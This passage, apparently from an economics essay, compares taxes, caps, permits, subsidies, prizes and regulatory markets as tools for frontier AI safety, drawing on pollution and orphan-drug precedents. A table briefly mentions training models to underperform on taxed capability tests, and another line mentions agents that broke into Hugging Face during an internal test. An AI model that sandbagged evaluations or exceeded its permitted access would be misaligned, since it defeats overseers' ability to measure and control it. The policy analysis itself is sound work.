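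Martin Weitzman worked out the general rule in 1974. In *Prices vs. Quantities*, the advantage of a tax over a cap is roughly

σ²(*c* − *b*) / 2*c*²,

where *c* is how fast the cost of cutting one more unit rises, *b* is how fast the benefit of cutting one more unit falls, and σ² measures how wrong the regulator may be about costs. If *b* is larger than *c*, the cap is better. Say the regulator may be wrong by $4 million a unit in either direction, so that σ² is 16, and *c* is 1. When *b* is 0.25, the tax is better by $6 million. When *b* is 4, because harm climbs steeply past some point, the cap is better by $24 million.

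Uncertainty about the harm drops out of Weitzman's formula for comparing taxes with caps, as long as it is unrelated to uncertainty about costs, because it makes both perform worse by the same amount. Not knowing how dangerous AI is therefore doesn't by itself favour a cap. The case for a cap depends on whether the danger rises sharply past some point. Weitzman also found that taxes do better when there are many independent producers, since a single price leads those who can make cuts most cheaply to make more of them. Frontier developers are few and use similar methods, which weakens that argument for a tax.

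There are good objections to preferring a cap. Kaplow and Shavell (2002) argue that the case against taxes assumes a fixed rate. A tax of $2 million a unit up to 100 units and $50 million a unit beyond that would also deter firms from exceeding 100 units, and the regulator could change the rate once it saw how firms responded. Weitzman's result also relies on known probabilities for costs and damages, as Hill (2024) notes in *Prices vs Quantities under Severe Uncertainty*, and nobody has those probabilities for frontier AI.

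The objection to caps that matters most for AI comes from climate economics. In *Climate Change Catastrophes*, Pizer (2003) found that the best cap was never more than 10 percent better than the best tax, even in a simulated world where damage soars after three degrees of warming, which should favor caps. A cap limits emissions, but the danger depends on temperature, and the link between the two is uncertain. In the model, doubling the carbon dioxide in the air eventually warms the planet by about 1.5 to 4.4 degrees. A cap on computing power has the same weakness, because it limits an ingredient of dangerous AI and leaves the danger uncertain. Pizer also found that either instrument was far better than doing nothing, so choosing between them may matter less than adopting one.

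### The sulfur dioxide market

The best-known permit market was created to reduce acid rain. In 1990 Congress set out to cut American emissions of sulfur dioxide, mostly from coal-fired power plants, by 10 million tons a year from their 1980 level. According to *The SO2 Allowance Trading System* (Schmalensee and Stavins, 2012), the program covered the 263 dirtiest generating units from 1995. From 2000 it capped emissions from about 3,200 units, nearly every fossil-fuel plant in the continental United States, at 8.95 million tons a year, half their 1980 level.

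The government gave plants their permits for free, and each permit allowed one ton of emissions. A plant that emitted less than its allocation could sell the spare permits or save them for later. Instruments measured emissions continuously. A plant that emitted more than its permits allowed owed $2,000 for each extra ton, and almost every plant complied.

Between 1990 and 2004, power plants' emissions fell from 15.9 million to 10.2 million tons, although the plants generated 25 percent more electricity from coal. Emissions fell below the cap in 2007 and reached 5.1 million tons by 2010. Studies estimate cost savings of 15 to 90 percent compared with rules prescribing how plants must cut emissions. The range is wide because the studies assumed different rules for comparison and covered different years.

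By one estimate, about a third of the early reductions came from railway deregulation rather than trading. Congress had deregulated rates some years earlier, which made it much cheaper to ship low-sulfur coal from Wyoming and Montana. Flexibility still helped, though, because a rule that made every plant install the same filter might have kept plants from using the cheaper coal.

The government was also lucky that the cap did so much good, because it had no credible estimate of the benefits of different limits when it chose one. It aimed for the point just before further cuts became much more expensive. Fine particles formed from sulfur dioxide later turned out to be killing people. Schmalensee and Stavins report benefits of $59 billion to $116 billion a year, over 95 percent of them to human health, against costs of $0.5 billion to $2 billion. With benefits that large, the cap was probably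 much too loose, but the law gave the Environmental Protection Agency no power to tighten it.

The agency's attempt to get round this led to the market's collapse. In 2005 it issued a rule that made plants in many eastern states hand over three permits for each ton instead of one. As plants prepared for the rule, the price of a permit passed $1,200. Several states and power companies sued, and in July 2008 a federal court struck the rule down, partly because unlimited trading between states couldn't guarantee that each state would stop its pollution from spoiling its neighbours' air, as the law required. The price fell from $315 to $115 in one day. The replacement rule allowed little trading across state lines, and by 2012 a permit sold for 56 cents.

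### What would an AI developer pay for?

The sulfur market depended on emissions that instruments could measure in tons and regulators could add up. It had thousands of generating units with different costs, so their owners had plenty of reasons to trade. A permit covered a ton from any plant, although the damage a ton does depends on where the plant is. Schmalensee and Stavins cite research suggesting that trading ratios based on damage could have done more good than a single price. Trading didn't create serious local hot spots, but the market collapsed after a court objected that it ignored where pollution came from and where it landed.

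AI meets these conditions poorly. No existing tool measures the risk a model creates, so a tax or permit has to be based on something else, and every candidate misses some of the risk.

| Base | What it misses | How a developer could cut its bill without cutting the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute (the computing power used to train a model) | Care, better methods, and computing power used after training | Split one training run into several, or train abroad |
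| Tested capability | Dangers that nobody has a test for | Train the model to do badly on the taxed tests |
| Revenue | Systems that the developer uses only internally | Bundle the model with another product, or book sales abroad |
| Measured incidents | Disasters that haven't happened yet | Report fewer incidents |

Training compute is the most practical base for a charge, because chips and data centres are hard to hide and governments already use training compute to decide which models to scrutinise. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes 10²⁶ operations as the emerging threshold, which only a few companies can reach, and only once or twice a year. But careful and careless developers would pay the same charge for the same compute, and safety experiments would also be charged if it covered all computing power.

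Compute also becomes a worse measure of danger once developers have to pay for it. American export controls restricted Chinese developers' access to advanced chips, and Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, argue that this pushed the Chinese company DeepSeek to find ways to match leading models at a fraction of the cost. They welcome the result because they want AI to use less energy. But it is a problem for safety, because a developer that got the same capability from half the compute would pay half the tax and be just as dangerous.

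Capability is more closely tied to the danger, but customers also pay for it, so a tax on it would discourage useful models along with harmful ones. A revenue tax would not have applied to the agents that broke into Hugging Face, because they were part of an internal test. A charge for measured incidents is liability with the money going to the government, and a developer that can't pay damages can't pay the charge either.

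In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, Faivre and Cen (2026) mention tax credits for firms that meet safety benchmarks. A compute tax with a large enough credit would reward developers for taking safety precautions as well as for using less compute. Someone would have to judge which developers qualified for the credit, a task insurers have struggled with.

### One dangerous system

A cap on the total makes sense when harm depends on the total, but a single AI system could cause most of the harm. Suppose a government issues 100 permits and the danger from a model rises with the square of the permits used to train it. If ten developers each use 10 permits to train one model, the combined danger is 10 × 10², or 1,000. If one developer buys all 100 and uses them to train one model, the danger is 100², or 10,000.

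Trading makes the second outcome more likely, because permits go to whoever will pay the most for them, and that may well be the developer planning the largest model. In *Prices vs Quantities vs Tradable Quantities*, Williams shows that fixed limits can work better than tradable ones when the things being regulated are not perfect substitutes. Ten modest models are a poor substitute for one enormous model. A limit on each model would address this, but developers couldn't trade it and so would lose the savings that make permits attractive.

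In a market with only a few buyers, the leading developer could also buy permits to stop its rivals from training. This might lower the risk in the race models, where having fewer competitors made developers less hasty, but it would raise prices for customers.

### When the regulator cannot see what developers believe

A tax can fail even if the government measures harm perfectly. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) models a developer that is more optimistic about its system than the regulator is. The developer can first sell the system to a limited number of users to learn how much harm it does, then either release it to everyone or withdraw it.

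Suppose a full release would earn the developer 100. The regulator expects the release to cause 150 in harm to outsiders, while the developer expects 50. If the government bills the developer for whatever harm occurs, the developer expects a profit of 50 and releases the system. An upfront tax of 150, based on the regulator's estimate, would prevent the release.

The advance tax still leads to a test of the wrong size. A test is worth running because it might show that the system is safe enough to release. If the regulator puts the chance of that at 50 percent and the developer puts it at 90 percent, the developer values the test 1.8 times as highly. If the chance of learning something also rises with the square root of the number of testers, the formulas imply that the developer will choose a test 1.8², or 3.24, times as large as the regulator would. If the regulator would expose 1 percent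 of users, the developer would expose more than 3 percent, even while paying tax on the expected harm to each of them.

An extra charge could shrink the test to the right size, but it would have to be larger for more optimistic developers. Every developer would then claim to be as worried as the regulator in order to pay less. So Guerreiro and colleagues recommend limits instead of a tax:

1. The regulator allows a full release if it expects the benefits to exceed the harm. Otherwise it allows only a test, and sets the maximum number of users.
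2. Once the results are in, the regulator either approves a full release or orders the developer to withdraw the system.

An optimistic developer will always go right up to the limit, so the regulator doesn't need to know how optimistic the developer is. The limit also works when a developer can't pay for large damages, because it doesn't depend on payment. A tax could have the same effect only by confiscating the revenue of any developer that departed from the limit, which would amount to a ban.

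In 2015 Britain introduced "sandboxes", where financial firms try new products on a few customers, and more than 50 financial regulators have since adopted similar schemes. AI developers sometimes limit a release voluntarily. Guerreiro and colleagues cite Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave a restricted group access to its Claude Mythos model in April 2026, before any wider release.

The model evaluates outcomes using the regulator's beliefs, so an overly pessimistic regulator would hold back good products and this would still count as a success. The result also requires that releases be reversible. If a release isn't, as when a developer lets anyone download an AI model, the rule becomes a single decision to allow or forbid it. As Choi and colleagues point out, the model also has only one developer. With several, the rule should remove much of the reward for releasing early,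 because nobody could sell widely before approval. The developers would probably race for approval instead, and the regulator would come under pressure to hurry.

### Proposals for AI

The most ambitious permit scheme is part of "Plan A", a scenario that Larsen and colleagues published in 2026. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) explains that countries would agree to cap their total production of computing hardware and robots and confine AI-run industry to special economic zones. Companies would bid for tradable permits, and governments would pay the proceeds to citizens as a dividend. If governments watched the zones closely, firms would find the charge hard to evade because they would have to pay before building anything.

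No country has adopted Plan A. A cap that covered every rival would slow them all, so a developer wouldn't fall behind by complying. But it would limit total resources without limiting how much of them went into one system. Restricting resources can also backfire in a market with few firms, as one of the race models showed, because firms may respond by cutting the resources they devote to safety.

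Bornstein and Bedi propose tradable permits for the computation used to run AI models, to save energy and help smaller companies compete. Whether permits would help smaller companies depends on who gets them. Many pollution markets give them to firms according to past emissions. If free AI permits covered 90 percent of past use, a developer that had used 100 units would get permits for 90, while a newcomer would have to buy all of its permits. The usual alternative is to give each firm permits in proportion to its output. That treats newcomers fairly, but the total would no longer be fixed, because a developer that doubled its output would get twice as many permits.

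Another proposal is a refundable deposit. A developer would pay it before releasing a model and get it back with interest if the model caused no safety problems within a set period. The government would already hold the money if something went wrong, which partly solves the problem of developers that can't pay. But a $500 million deposit would be a much bigger burden for a startup than for Google. Deposits work well for bottles because a shop can see whether the bottle has come back, but an AI developer waiting for its refund would have a strong reason to keep quiet about an incident.

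Most of the AI taxes that politicians have proposed have little to do with safety. Faivre and Cen list several in the United States. Senator Bernie Sanders's bill would start a public wealth fund with a one-time tax on large AI companies, paid in shares. Senator Mark Kelly wants technology firms to pay into a fund for workers, infrastructure and environmental damage, and Senator Elizabeth Warren has called for an AI tax that accounts for data centres' energy use. A one-time tax in shares would move wealth to the public, but it would not make safety precautions more profitable, because a developer would owe the same amount whether or not it took them.

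Virginia's lawmakers approved what appears to be the first American tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use. Such a tax is easy to collect because power companies already meter electricity, but it is unlikely to affect a race between developers. In 2024 Hebous and Vernon-Lin proposed taxing data centres 5.2 cents per kilowatt-hour to reflect their pollution. Bornstein and Bedi estimate that OpenAI used about 850,000 kilowatt-hours a day to answer users' questions. The tax on that electricity would be around $44,000 a day, or $16 million a year, which is trivial for a company that spends billions on computing. A tax meant to reflect catastrophic risk could be far larger, but Faivre and Cen consider the probability of a catastrophe and its expected harm too speculative to measure well.

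A levy that pays for safety work avoids this difficulty, because the government needs to know only what the work costs. It would also end free riding, and no developer would fall behind, because all would pay. In the earlier example, a levy of 1.2 on each of the five developers would pay for the detection method, which was worth 4 to each, leaving each 2.8 better off.

Faivre and Cen make a similar case for using AI taxes to fund public oversight, including testing tools, audits and an incident-reporting system. In the 2026 budget, Congress set aside up to $10 million for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests frontier models. If the industry's sales were $100 billion, a 0.1 percent levy would raise ten times as much. Developers would probably pass most of it on to customers, who would hardly notice. Tobacco companies already help pay for their own regulation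 through fees to the Food and Drug Administration.

The law would have to reserve the levy's revenue, or a later government could spend it on something else. In the United States, a levy has a political advantage over most safety rules, because the Senate can pass tax measures with a simple majority under its budget procedure. Even so, none of the American taxes that Faivre and Cen list has safety research as its stated purpose.

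## Subsidies, prizes and purchase commitments

Taxes and liability charge a developer for the harm its own systems may do. They give it no reason to reduce harm from its rivals' systems, so it will still undervalue a safety tool that everyone could use. Paying developers makes most sense for work that helps everyone but earns its maker little.

A tool that finds hidden flaws in AI models might cost $30 million to develop and be worth $10 million to the company that makes it and $200 million to society as a whole, including that company. The company would lose $20 million by making the tool, so it wouldn't make it. Any payment above $20 million would change that decision and leave society about $170 million better off. With a payment of $15 million, the company still wouldn't make the tool, while a payment of $50 million would be more than twice what was needed. The government rarely knows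 how much such a tool is worth to the company, and the company has an incentive to understate it.

A general offer will therefore also pay some companies for work they would have done anyway. Suppose ten companies could each build a tool for $30 million, and the government offers to pay 70 percent of the cost, or $21 million, leaving each company to pay $9 million. Four companies value their tools at $35 million and would build them without help, but they take the subsidy too. Three value theirs at $10 million and build them only because of the offer, and three value theirs at $5 million and refuse. The government spends $147 million on seven subsidies and gets three extra tools, at $49 million each. That is a good price for a tool worth $200 million, but more than half the money goes to the four companies that would have built theirs anyway.

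Subsidies are an expensive way to stop a race. In the earlier example of two competing developers, a subsidy covering the whole cost of safety wasn't enough to make either firm careful. A reward of slightly more than 18 per firm would work as well as a fine of that size. Firms that comply never pay the fine, but taxpayers would have to pay both rewards, about 36 in total, to spare outsiders 60 of harm. Each firm would earn about 58, more than double what it earns by racing.

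### Paying for effort or for results

Push funding pays for research in advance. With pull funding, a funder promises to pay for a result once it exists. The difference matters when the research may fail. Suppose the $30 million tool has a one in four chance of working and would be worth $10 million to its maker if it did. The maker can expect to get back $2.5 million, so a grant has to be at least $27.5 million. A prize for a working tool has to be at least $110 million, because the prize and the tool would then be worth $120 million together, and a one in four chance of that is worth $30 million.

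The grant and the prize each cost the public $27.5 million on average. Taxpayers lose their money three times in four with the grant, whereas with the prize the company loses its $30 million in those cases. The company will therefore probably want extra compensation for the risk, and a startup may be unable to bear that risk.

The prize spares the funder from judging each company's chance of success. A company that privately puts its chance at one in ten won't compete for the prize, because it would spend $30 million for an expected return of $12 million. It would still accept a grant that covered its costs. *Advance Market Commitments* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020) recommends pull funding partly for this reason, but to supplement grants rather than replace them.

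| Payment | Who loses if the work fails | What the funder must judge |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | The funder | Which people and ideas are promising |
| Tax credit | The company, and the funder for its share | Which spending counts as safety work |
| Free computing power | The funder, and researchers who gave their time | What the researchers use it for |
| Prize | The company | Whether the result works |
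| Purchase commitment | The company | Whether the product works, and how much of it buyers need |

Pull funding also requires companies to trust that the funder will pay. Once a company has spent its $30 million, the funder could save money by offering less than it promised, and a company that expects this won't start. A binding contract helps prevent this. A prize that goes only to the first company to finish has another drawback for AI because it rewards haste.

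### Tax credits for rare diseases

Developing a drug costs about as much for 5,000 patients as for 5 million, so American drug companies used to neglect rare diseases. In 1983 Congress passed the Orphan Drug Act, which gave companies a tax credit for half the cost of clinical trials. It also gave each approved drug seven years in which no competitor could sell the same drug for the same disease. The tax credit is push funding, while the exclusivity is pull funding because it has value only if the drug reaches the market.

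At first, a company had to show that it couldn't expect to recover its costs from American sales. Few companies responded, and Congress replaced this test in 1984 with a limit of 200,000 American patients. Congress cut the tax credit to 25 percent in 2017.

Regulators approved only 10 drugs for rare diseases in the decade before the Orphan Drug Act. They approved 274 between 2006 and 2015, according to *The Orphan Drug Act at 35* (Bagley, Berger and colleagues, 2019). *A comprehensive study of the rare diseases and conditions* (Fermaglich and Miller, 2023) counted 392 rare diseases with at least one approved drug by the end of 2022, still only about 5 percent of all rare diseases.

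Advances in genetics account for some of the increase. To isolate the act's effect, *Do Market Incentives Generate Innovation or Balkanization?* (Yin, 2006) compared rare diseases with slightly more common ones that didn't qualify. On average, the act raised the number of new trials started each year for long-recognized rare diseases by 68 percent. For the rarest diseases, the increase soon faded, probably because companies were finishing drugs they had shelved. *Market incentives and pharmaceutical innovation* (Yin, 2008) suggests why: a tax credit lowers the cost of research but doesn't increase sales, so it has less effect where there are few buyers.

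Some of the money was wasted. Yin estimates that about a quarter of the trials the act generated were for "new" rare diseases, which companies had created by dividing a common disease into small enough groups of patients. At least a tenth were trials that companies would have run anyway under another label.

Humira, the best-selling drug in the United States in 2017, shows how hard it is to tell waste from progress. It was first a treatment for rheumatoid arthritis, a common disease, and later gained four approvals for rare conditions. Bagley and colleagues found that approvals for childhood arthritis and childhood Crohn's disease hardly changed spending on Humira for those patients, perhaps because doctors were already prescribing it. After an approval for a rare skin disease, spending on Humira for patients with that disease rose from $1.75 million to more than $10 million in the same insurance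 data, but the company might have sought that approval without the incentives.

The credit cost taxpayers an estimated $2.3 billion in 2017. Patients and insurers also pay through the drugs' prices. In 2014 the average list price was $118,820 a year for an orphan drug and $23,331 for other drugs, according to RAPS, a society for specialists in drug regulation. Critics argue that at such prices companies would develop many of these drugs without help. Congress nevertheless increased the benefits in 2025 with a law that exempts more orphan drugs from Medicare's price negotiations or delays their inclusion. The law will cost $8.8 billion by 2034, according to KFF's *People with Medicare Will Face Higher Costs for Some Orphan Drugs* (2025).

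Bagley and colleagues suggest taking back the value of the incentives if a drug is sold to more patients than the limit allows. This would make it less profitable to divide up common diseases, without discouraging work on rare ones. The regulator would also not have to guess a company's intentions in advance.

### A promise to buy vaccines

Pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia, killed more than 700,000 young children a year in developing countries, according to a 2007 estimate. That year, five countries and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion towards buying vaccines against it through an advance market commitment, a promise to subsidize purchases of a product that meets a set standard. Manufacturers could get ten-year contracts at up to $3.50 a dose, plus a share of the $1.5 billion as a bonus on the first doses they sold.

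A manufacturer's share of the fund depended on how much it promised to supply. According to Kremer and colleagues, who helped design the scheme, the projected need was 200 million doses a year, so a company that promised 30 million secured 15 percent of the fund, or $225 million. If the scheme had simply paid a bonus per dose, a single manufacturer could have built a small factory and slowly collected the whole fund.

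In 2010, GSK and Pfizer each promised to supply 30 million doses of pneumococcal vaccine a year, and they later promised more. By 2016, annual distribution had passed 160 million doses, and the price later fell to $2.90. Kremer and colleagues report that the vaccines had reached more than 150 million children by 2020 and saved an estimated 700,000 lives. In a later model, described in Medical Xpress' *Expanding use of pneumococcal conjugate vaccines could save 700,000 children* (2024), the number of lives saved reaches almost the same total only by 2030. The earlier estimate may therefore be too high, unless the two estimates cover different countries.

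It is less clear how many of these lives the commitment saved, because the vaccines were nearly ready when donors made it. One already protected against the strains common in rich countries, and others were in late trials. Kremer and colleagues admit that nobody knows what would have happened without the commitment. They compare the pneumococcal vaccine with one for rotavirus, which donors supported over a similar period without such a commitment. Coverage in the poorer countries caught up with the world average almost five years faster for the pneumococcal vaccine. At the rotavirus vaccine's pace, 67 million fewer infants would have received it. But the comparison covers only two vaccines, which may have differed in other ways.

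Gavi, the vaccine alliance that supervised the scheme, found no evidence in its final evaluation that the scheme had sped up research. It concluded that the scheme had given manufacturers the confidence to expand production, though there were serious shortages in the first three or four years. It also thought demand might have been high without the scheme.

Some activists complained that $3.50 exceeded the cost of making a dose. Kremer and colleagues concede at least one company would probably have accepted less, but they think offering too little is a worse mistake than offering too much. They calculated that $3.50 was a better offer than $2 even if there was only a 4 percent chance that manufacturers would refuse $2.

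The vaccine scheme is a better model for spreading an AI safety tool that nearly works than for inventing a new one. A government could promise to pay for a tool that finds flaws referees have planted in test models. It could pay part of the reward only as developers adopt the tool and contribute to its price. Kremer and colleagues recommend that countries make a similar contribution when a vaccine is still far from ready, so that donors don't pay for one that meets the specification but nobody wants.

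### Catalytic regulation

*Catalytic Regulation* (Arbel, 2026), an essay published by AI Frontiers, proposes a set of rewards for AI safety in the United States. Arbel, a law professor, thinks rewards have a better chance than mandates while the federal government is trying to remove rules on AI. Rewards could also produce the safety methods that a later law would require.

| Reward | How it would work | Who would pay |
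|---|---|---|
| Safety research credit | Developers pay less tax when they do safety research | Taxpayers |
| Safety usage credit | Customers get, for example, 10 percent of their spending on certified AI off their tax | Taxpayers |
| AI Safety Charter | Leading firms on safety get priority for federal contracts, faster security clearances, simpler compliance and government data | Mostly taxpayers, and rivals that lose contracts |
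| Patents with compulsory licensing | Rivals may use a safety invention for a modest fee | Rival developers |
| Presidential medal and public leaderboard | Developers compete for prestige, and medal winners must publish some of their safety methods | Taxpayers, though very little |

Arbel's main example is Volvo, which introduced the three-point seat belt in 1959 and let its competitors use the design. Ford had offered seat belts three years earlier for $9 and gained little from them, but Volvo built a lasting reputation for safety. Arbel wants rewards that would make a similar choice attractive to an AI developer.

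The example supports a narrower conclusion, because a seat belt protects the person who buys the car, while many AI safeguards protect strangers. Volvo's generosity also didn't change the industry quickly. Arbel notes that federal law didn't require seat belts in new cars until nine years later, and that three-point belts took decades to become universal.

Of the five rewards, the research credit is the easiest to compare with existing policy, because American companies already get a tax credit for research. Under the simpler method described in the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Tax Expenditures FY2027* (2025), the credit is 14 percent of qualifying spending above half the company's average for the previous three years. A $30 million safety tool that qualified would typically earn its maker $4.2 million, but the company would lose half of that over the next three years because the spending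 would raise its average. Research on more capable models earns the same rate, so the credit doesn't favour safety. A special credit for safety tools would be worth $7.5 million at the current orphan drug rate of 25 percent and $15 million at the original rate of 50 percent, both less than the $20 million the tool's maker needed.

The usage credit could do more to address competition, because it would win customers for a careful developer rather than just paying for its research. It would also reach foreign developers that sell to Americans. Arbel compares it to tax breaks for energy-efficient appliances, which led manufacturers in Asia to redesign their products. But the credit helps only after release, because customers can't buy a model that is still in testing. It could also become very expensive, since a 10 percent credit would cost up to $10 billion a year if certified models had annual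 sales of $100 billion. If every frontier developer qualified, none would gain an advantage over the others.

### The government as customer and funder

Governments can also attach safety conditions to what they buy. If meeting a condition costs a developer $15 million and the contract brings a profit of $25 million, the developer will comply without a subsidy. Arbel cites Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War as a sign of how much federal purchasing matters even to a leading developer.

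A safety condition in a government contract protects the public only if it changes what the developer does for all its customers. A developer that can make a separate version for the government may leave its other customers' models unchanged. Conditions on how a company trains its models or guards them against theft are harder to confine to one customer. But agencies also want capable models at low prices, so they may waive a condition that excludes the best model. An agency that is an important customer can also insist on fewer safeguards.

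Grants avoid these conflicts by paying researchers who don't sell AI. The UK AI Security Institute's *Alignment Project*, for example, recently awarded more than £27 million to over 60 projects on making AI systems behave as intended. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, and the project can also offer free computing power. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, according to the UK government, so developers are already paying for some of this work. CIFAR, a Canadian research organization, is funding four projects in the same program at $165,000 each for a year.

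These sums are small. The whole British round would pay for roughly one tool like the one in the first example. The funding is also too unreliable for a researcher to hire a team for several years. In February 2026 the UK government promised a second round, but the institute has since closed applications and says it is unlikely to run a similar program this year.

### Would the money buy safety?

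A developer could collect a safety credit by relabeling ordinary work. If it described $400 million of routine product testing as safety research, a 25 percent credit would pay it $100 million for work it was already doing. Arbel argues that it would be irrational for developers to risk their reputations by diverting a modest subsidy to capabilities, since they already have all the reason they need to invest in them. But a developer can claim the credit without diverting anything, by renaming existing work as some drug companies did. Arbel also proposes audits, which would help, though the auditor would need a workable definition of safety research.

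Paying only for spending above a company's past level would reduce this waste, but it would give less to developers that had been careful all along. In *Racing to Safety*, Eyal-Cohen and Arbel instead propose taking back tax benefits from unsafe developers and spending the money on public safety work. This resembles the proposal to recover incentives given for orphan drugs that became widely used, but counting patients is easier than deciding which developer was unsafe.

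Some safety research also speeds up capabilities. Making an AI agent more reliable at following instructions, for example, prevents accidents and makes the agent easier to sell. Even a grant for pure safety work can speed up capabilities if the developer would have done the work anyway, because the grant frees the developer's own money for other uses. In one of the race models described earlier, extra resources increased the risk of catastrophe when there were many firms. Funders can limit the effect on capabilities by choosing work with little commercial value, such as tests for dangers that customers never encounter. Such work needs the largest subsidies, but it is also the least likely to happen without them.

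The effect of a subsidy also depends on which developer receives it. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax* models two competing developers, with the "safety tax" being the extra cost of making a system safe. In this model, subsidizing the more cautious developer is usually better if its rival sees almost no danger. If the rival is only moderately less cautious, subsidizing the rival is sometimes better. To choose between them, a government would need to know what both developers believe about the danger, and they could easily misrepresent it.

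Many people will object to paying some of the world's richest companies to be careful. Arbel replies that the orphan drug credit also went to rich companies, and that it worked by changing how they spent additional money. Rich companies may still spend less on safety than they promise. OpenAI, for instance, promised its safety team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured, but Arbel says the team got only 1 to 2 percent. Arbel is right about the economics, because even a rich company will turn down a project that loses $20 million. The payments may still seem unfair, but a levy on developers could address this by making the industry fund them. A tax credit may also favour established companies over startups, because a company that makes no profit usually owes no income tax. The orphan drug credit lets such companies save the credit for later years, but a startup may need the money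 now.

A different weakness of prizes and leaderboards is that developers will work on whatever the judges measure. Arbel argues that prestige is hard to fake because a developer can't keep topping a public leaderboard without real technical achievement, but that achievement may not be in safety. Arbel acknowledges that scores on many safety tests rise as models become more capable, so a leaderboard built on those tests could reward the developer that advances capabilities fastest. Companies may also lobby over the rules. Kremer and colleagues warn that vaccine manufacturers have reason to push for specifications that fit their own products and exclude their rivals'.

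The evidence that prestige works is also weaker than it looks. Arbel cites an estimate that an American award for business quality produced benefits worth about 820 times its costs, but the agency that runs the award commissioned the analysis. Workplaces in a federal safety recognition scheme have injury rates about half their industry's average, but the scheme may have caused little of the difference because safe workplaces are the most likely to join.

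A prize committee could keep its tests secret, change them every year and withhold payment until a tool had worked in practice. These measures would make cheating harder but would also make honest companies less sure of being paid. If a company thought there was a one in ten chance that the committee would wrongly reject its working tool, the prize would have to rise from $110 million to about $122 million.

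## Paying private bodies to oversee developers

Most of the measures described so far need someone who can tell a careful developer from a careless one. Insurers have to set premiums, tax offices check claims for safety research, and juries estimate how bad a near miss could have been. Few people outside the developers have the skill and access to do this well. A regulatory market would create paid work for such people. The government would decide how safe AI has to be and license private regulators, and developers would have to buy oversight from those regulators.

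### How a regulatory market works

Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, set out the latest version of a proposal they first published in 2019. Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar who also co-wrote the 2019 paper on cooperation between developers. Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic, which would be one of the regulated companies. Their market would work like this:

1. The government sets the outcomes it wants. An outcome can be a number, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, or a principle, such as public confidence in road safety.
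2. Private regulators, which can be companies or non-profits, apply for licenses by showing that their methods achieve those outcomes.
3. Each developer must sign a contract with a licensed regulator and pay its fees. The regulator can then inspect the developer, impose requirements and, if the government authorizes it, collect fines.
4. The government audits the regulators, and suspends or revokes the license of any that fail to deliver the outcomes.

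Developers can switch regulators, so the regulators compete. They are meant to compete on price and convenience, never on leniency. Suppose one regulator of self-driving cars keeps accidents below the limit with manual inspections that cost each carmaker $10 million a year. A rival writes software that spots dangerous driving in the cars' data, and meets the same limit for $6 million. Carmakers will move to the rival. A third regulator that charges $3 million but lets accidents rise above the limit should lose its license.

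Hadfield and Clark's main example for frontier AI is red teaming, in which testers try to make a model do something harmful. The government would set a date by which every frontier developer needed a contract with a licensed red-teaming company. A red-teaming company could get a license only if its tests gave high confidence that a model couldn't help terrorists make biological weapons. A group of experts would decide what counted as high confidence and revise that standard as the science improved.

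This is harder than counting car crashes, because nobody can count the attacks that a good test prevented. A government that waits for an attack to reveal a bad regulator will act too late. The experts would therefore have to judge regulators largely by their methods, which is the part of regulation that governments find hardest.

### The two deficits

Hadfield and Clark want the design to fix two weaknesses in how governments now regulate AI. They call the first a technical deficit, because legislatures and agencies can't turn their goals into technical requirements fast enough. China has moved faster than most governments. Its standards for chatbots require test banks of at least 500 questions that a model should refuse and 500 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of the first set and no more than 5 percent of the second. Those rules are clear, but Hadfield and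 Clark point out nobody knows how they affect the quality and cost of the models. A developer can also train a model to do well on a test whose form never changes. A private regulator would have a commercial reason to keep developing better tests.

That kind of investment has some precedent. After the 2008 financial crisis, governments made banks report far more about their risks, and private vendors supplied most of the software that automates this reporting. This is evidence that demand created by regulation attracts investors. But the software mainly helped banks comply with written rules, so it is much weaker evidence that the resulting products make anyone safer.

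The democratic deficit arises when governments leave the details to industry. Standards bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) write many of the technical rules for AI, and most of the engineers on their committees work for companies that will adopt those rules. Hadfield and Clark accept this arrangement for steam boilers, because everyone agrees that explosions should be prevented, but they object to it for discrimination. ISO published a set of statistical measures of bias in 2021, but in most of the economy judges, juries and specialized regulators decide what counts as discrimination, and they ultimately answer to the public. The public also can't easily get access to the standards. Hadfield and Clark paid about $2,500 for 14 of ISO's AI standards and had to agree not to share them.

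In a regulatory market, an elected government would set the goal and leave engineers to choose only how to reach it. Each country could license the regulators it trusted. A developer could then satisfy several countries by hiring one regulator they all accepted, even if those countries hadn't agreed on a common rule.

### Optional oversight in return for legal protection

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes voluntary oversight. A developer could opt in to supervision by a government-authorized private body, which would check that the developer met a heightened standard of care. In return, the developer would be protected from tort claims over harm users caused by misusing its models. Dean Ball was a fellow at Fathom when he wrote the paper, and AI Frontiers reports that Fathom turned the idea into model legislation.

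Ball proposes that private bodies supervise whole companies instead of individual models, because developers update their models almost weekly and use some of them only internally. Government could authorize several of these bodies, with different methods. The scheme would have to be more attractive to developers than ordinary liability law, since any developer that found it too burdensome could stay out.

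That freedom is a problem if the wrong developers stay out. The two developers from the liability section each have a 1 percent chance of doing $10 billion in harm. In this example, the harm would come from a user's misuse, and certification requires a $30 million safeguard that would halve the chance of it.

| | Developer with $100 billion | Developer with $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost without certification | $80 million (it buys the safeguard and expects $50 million in damages) | $10 million (it doesn't buy the safeguard) |
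| Cost with certification | $30 million | $30 million |
| Decision | Opts in | Stays out |

The rich developer opts in, although it would have bought the safeguard anyway. The poor one, which needs supervision more, stays out. Nobody is any safer, and the rich developer's victims lose $50 million of expected compensation.

The example makes Ball's proposal look weak because it assumes that courts already work well against a developer that can pay. If victims often fail to prove their case, the developer has less reason to buy the safeguard on its own initiative, but also less reason to want legal protection. The proposal looks better if developers fear unpredictable juries and would pay for certainty, or if a private supervisor would notice dangers that the developer missed. But it is unlikely to stop developers from racing, because each would have to value the legal protection and extra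 customers more than what it gains from speed.

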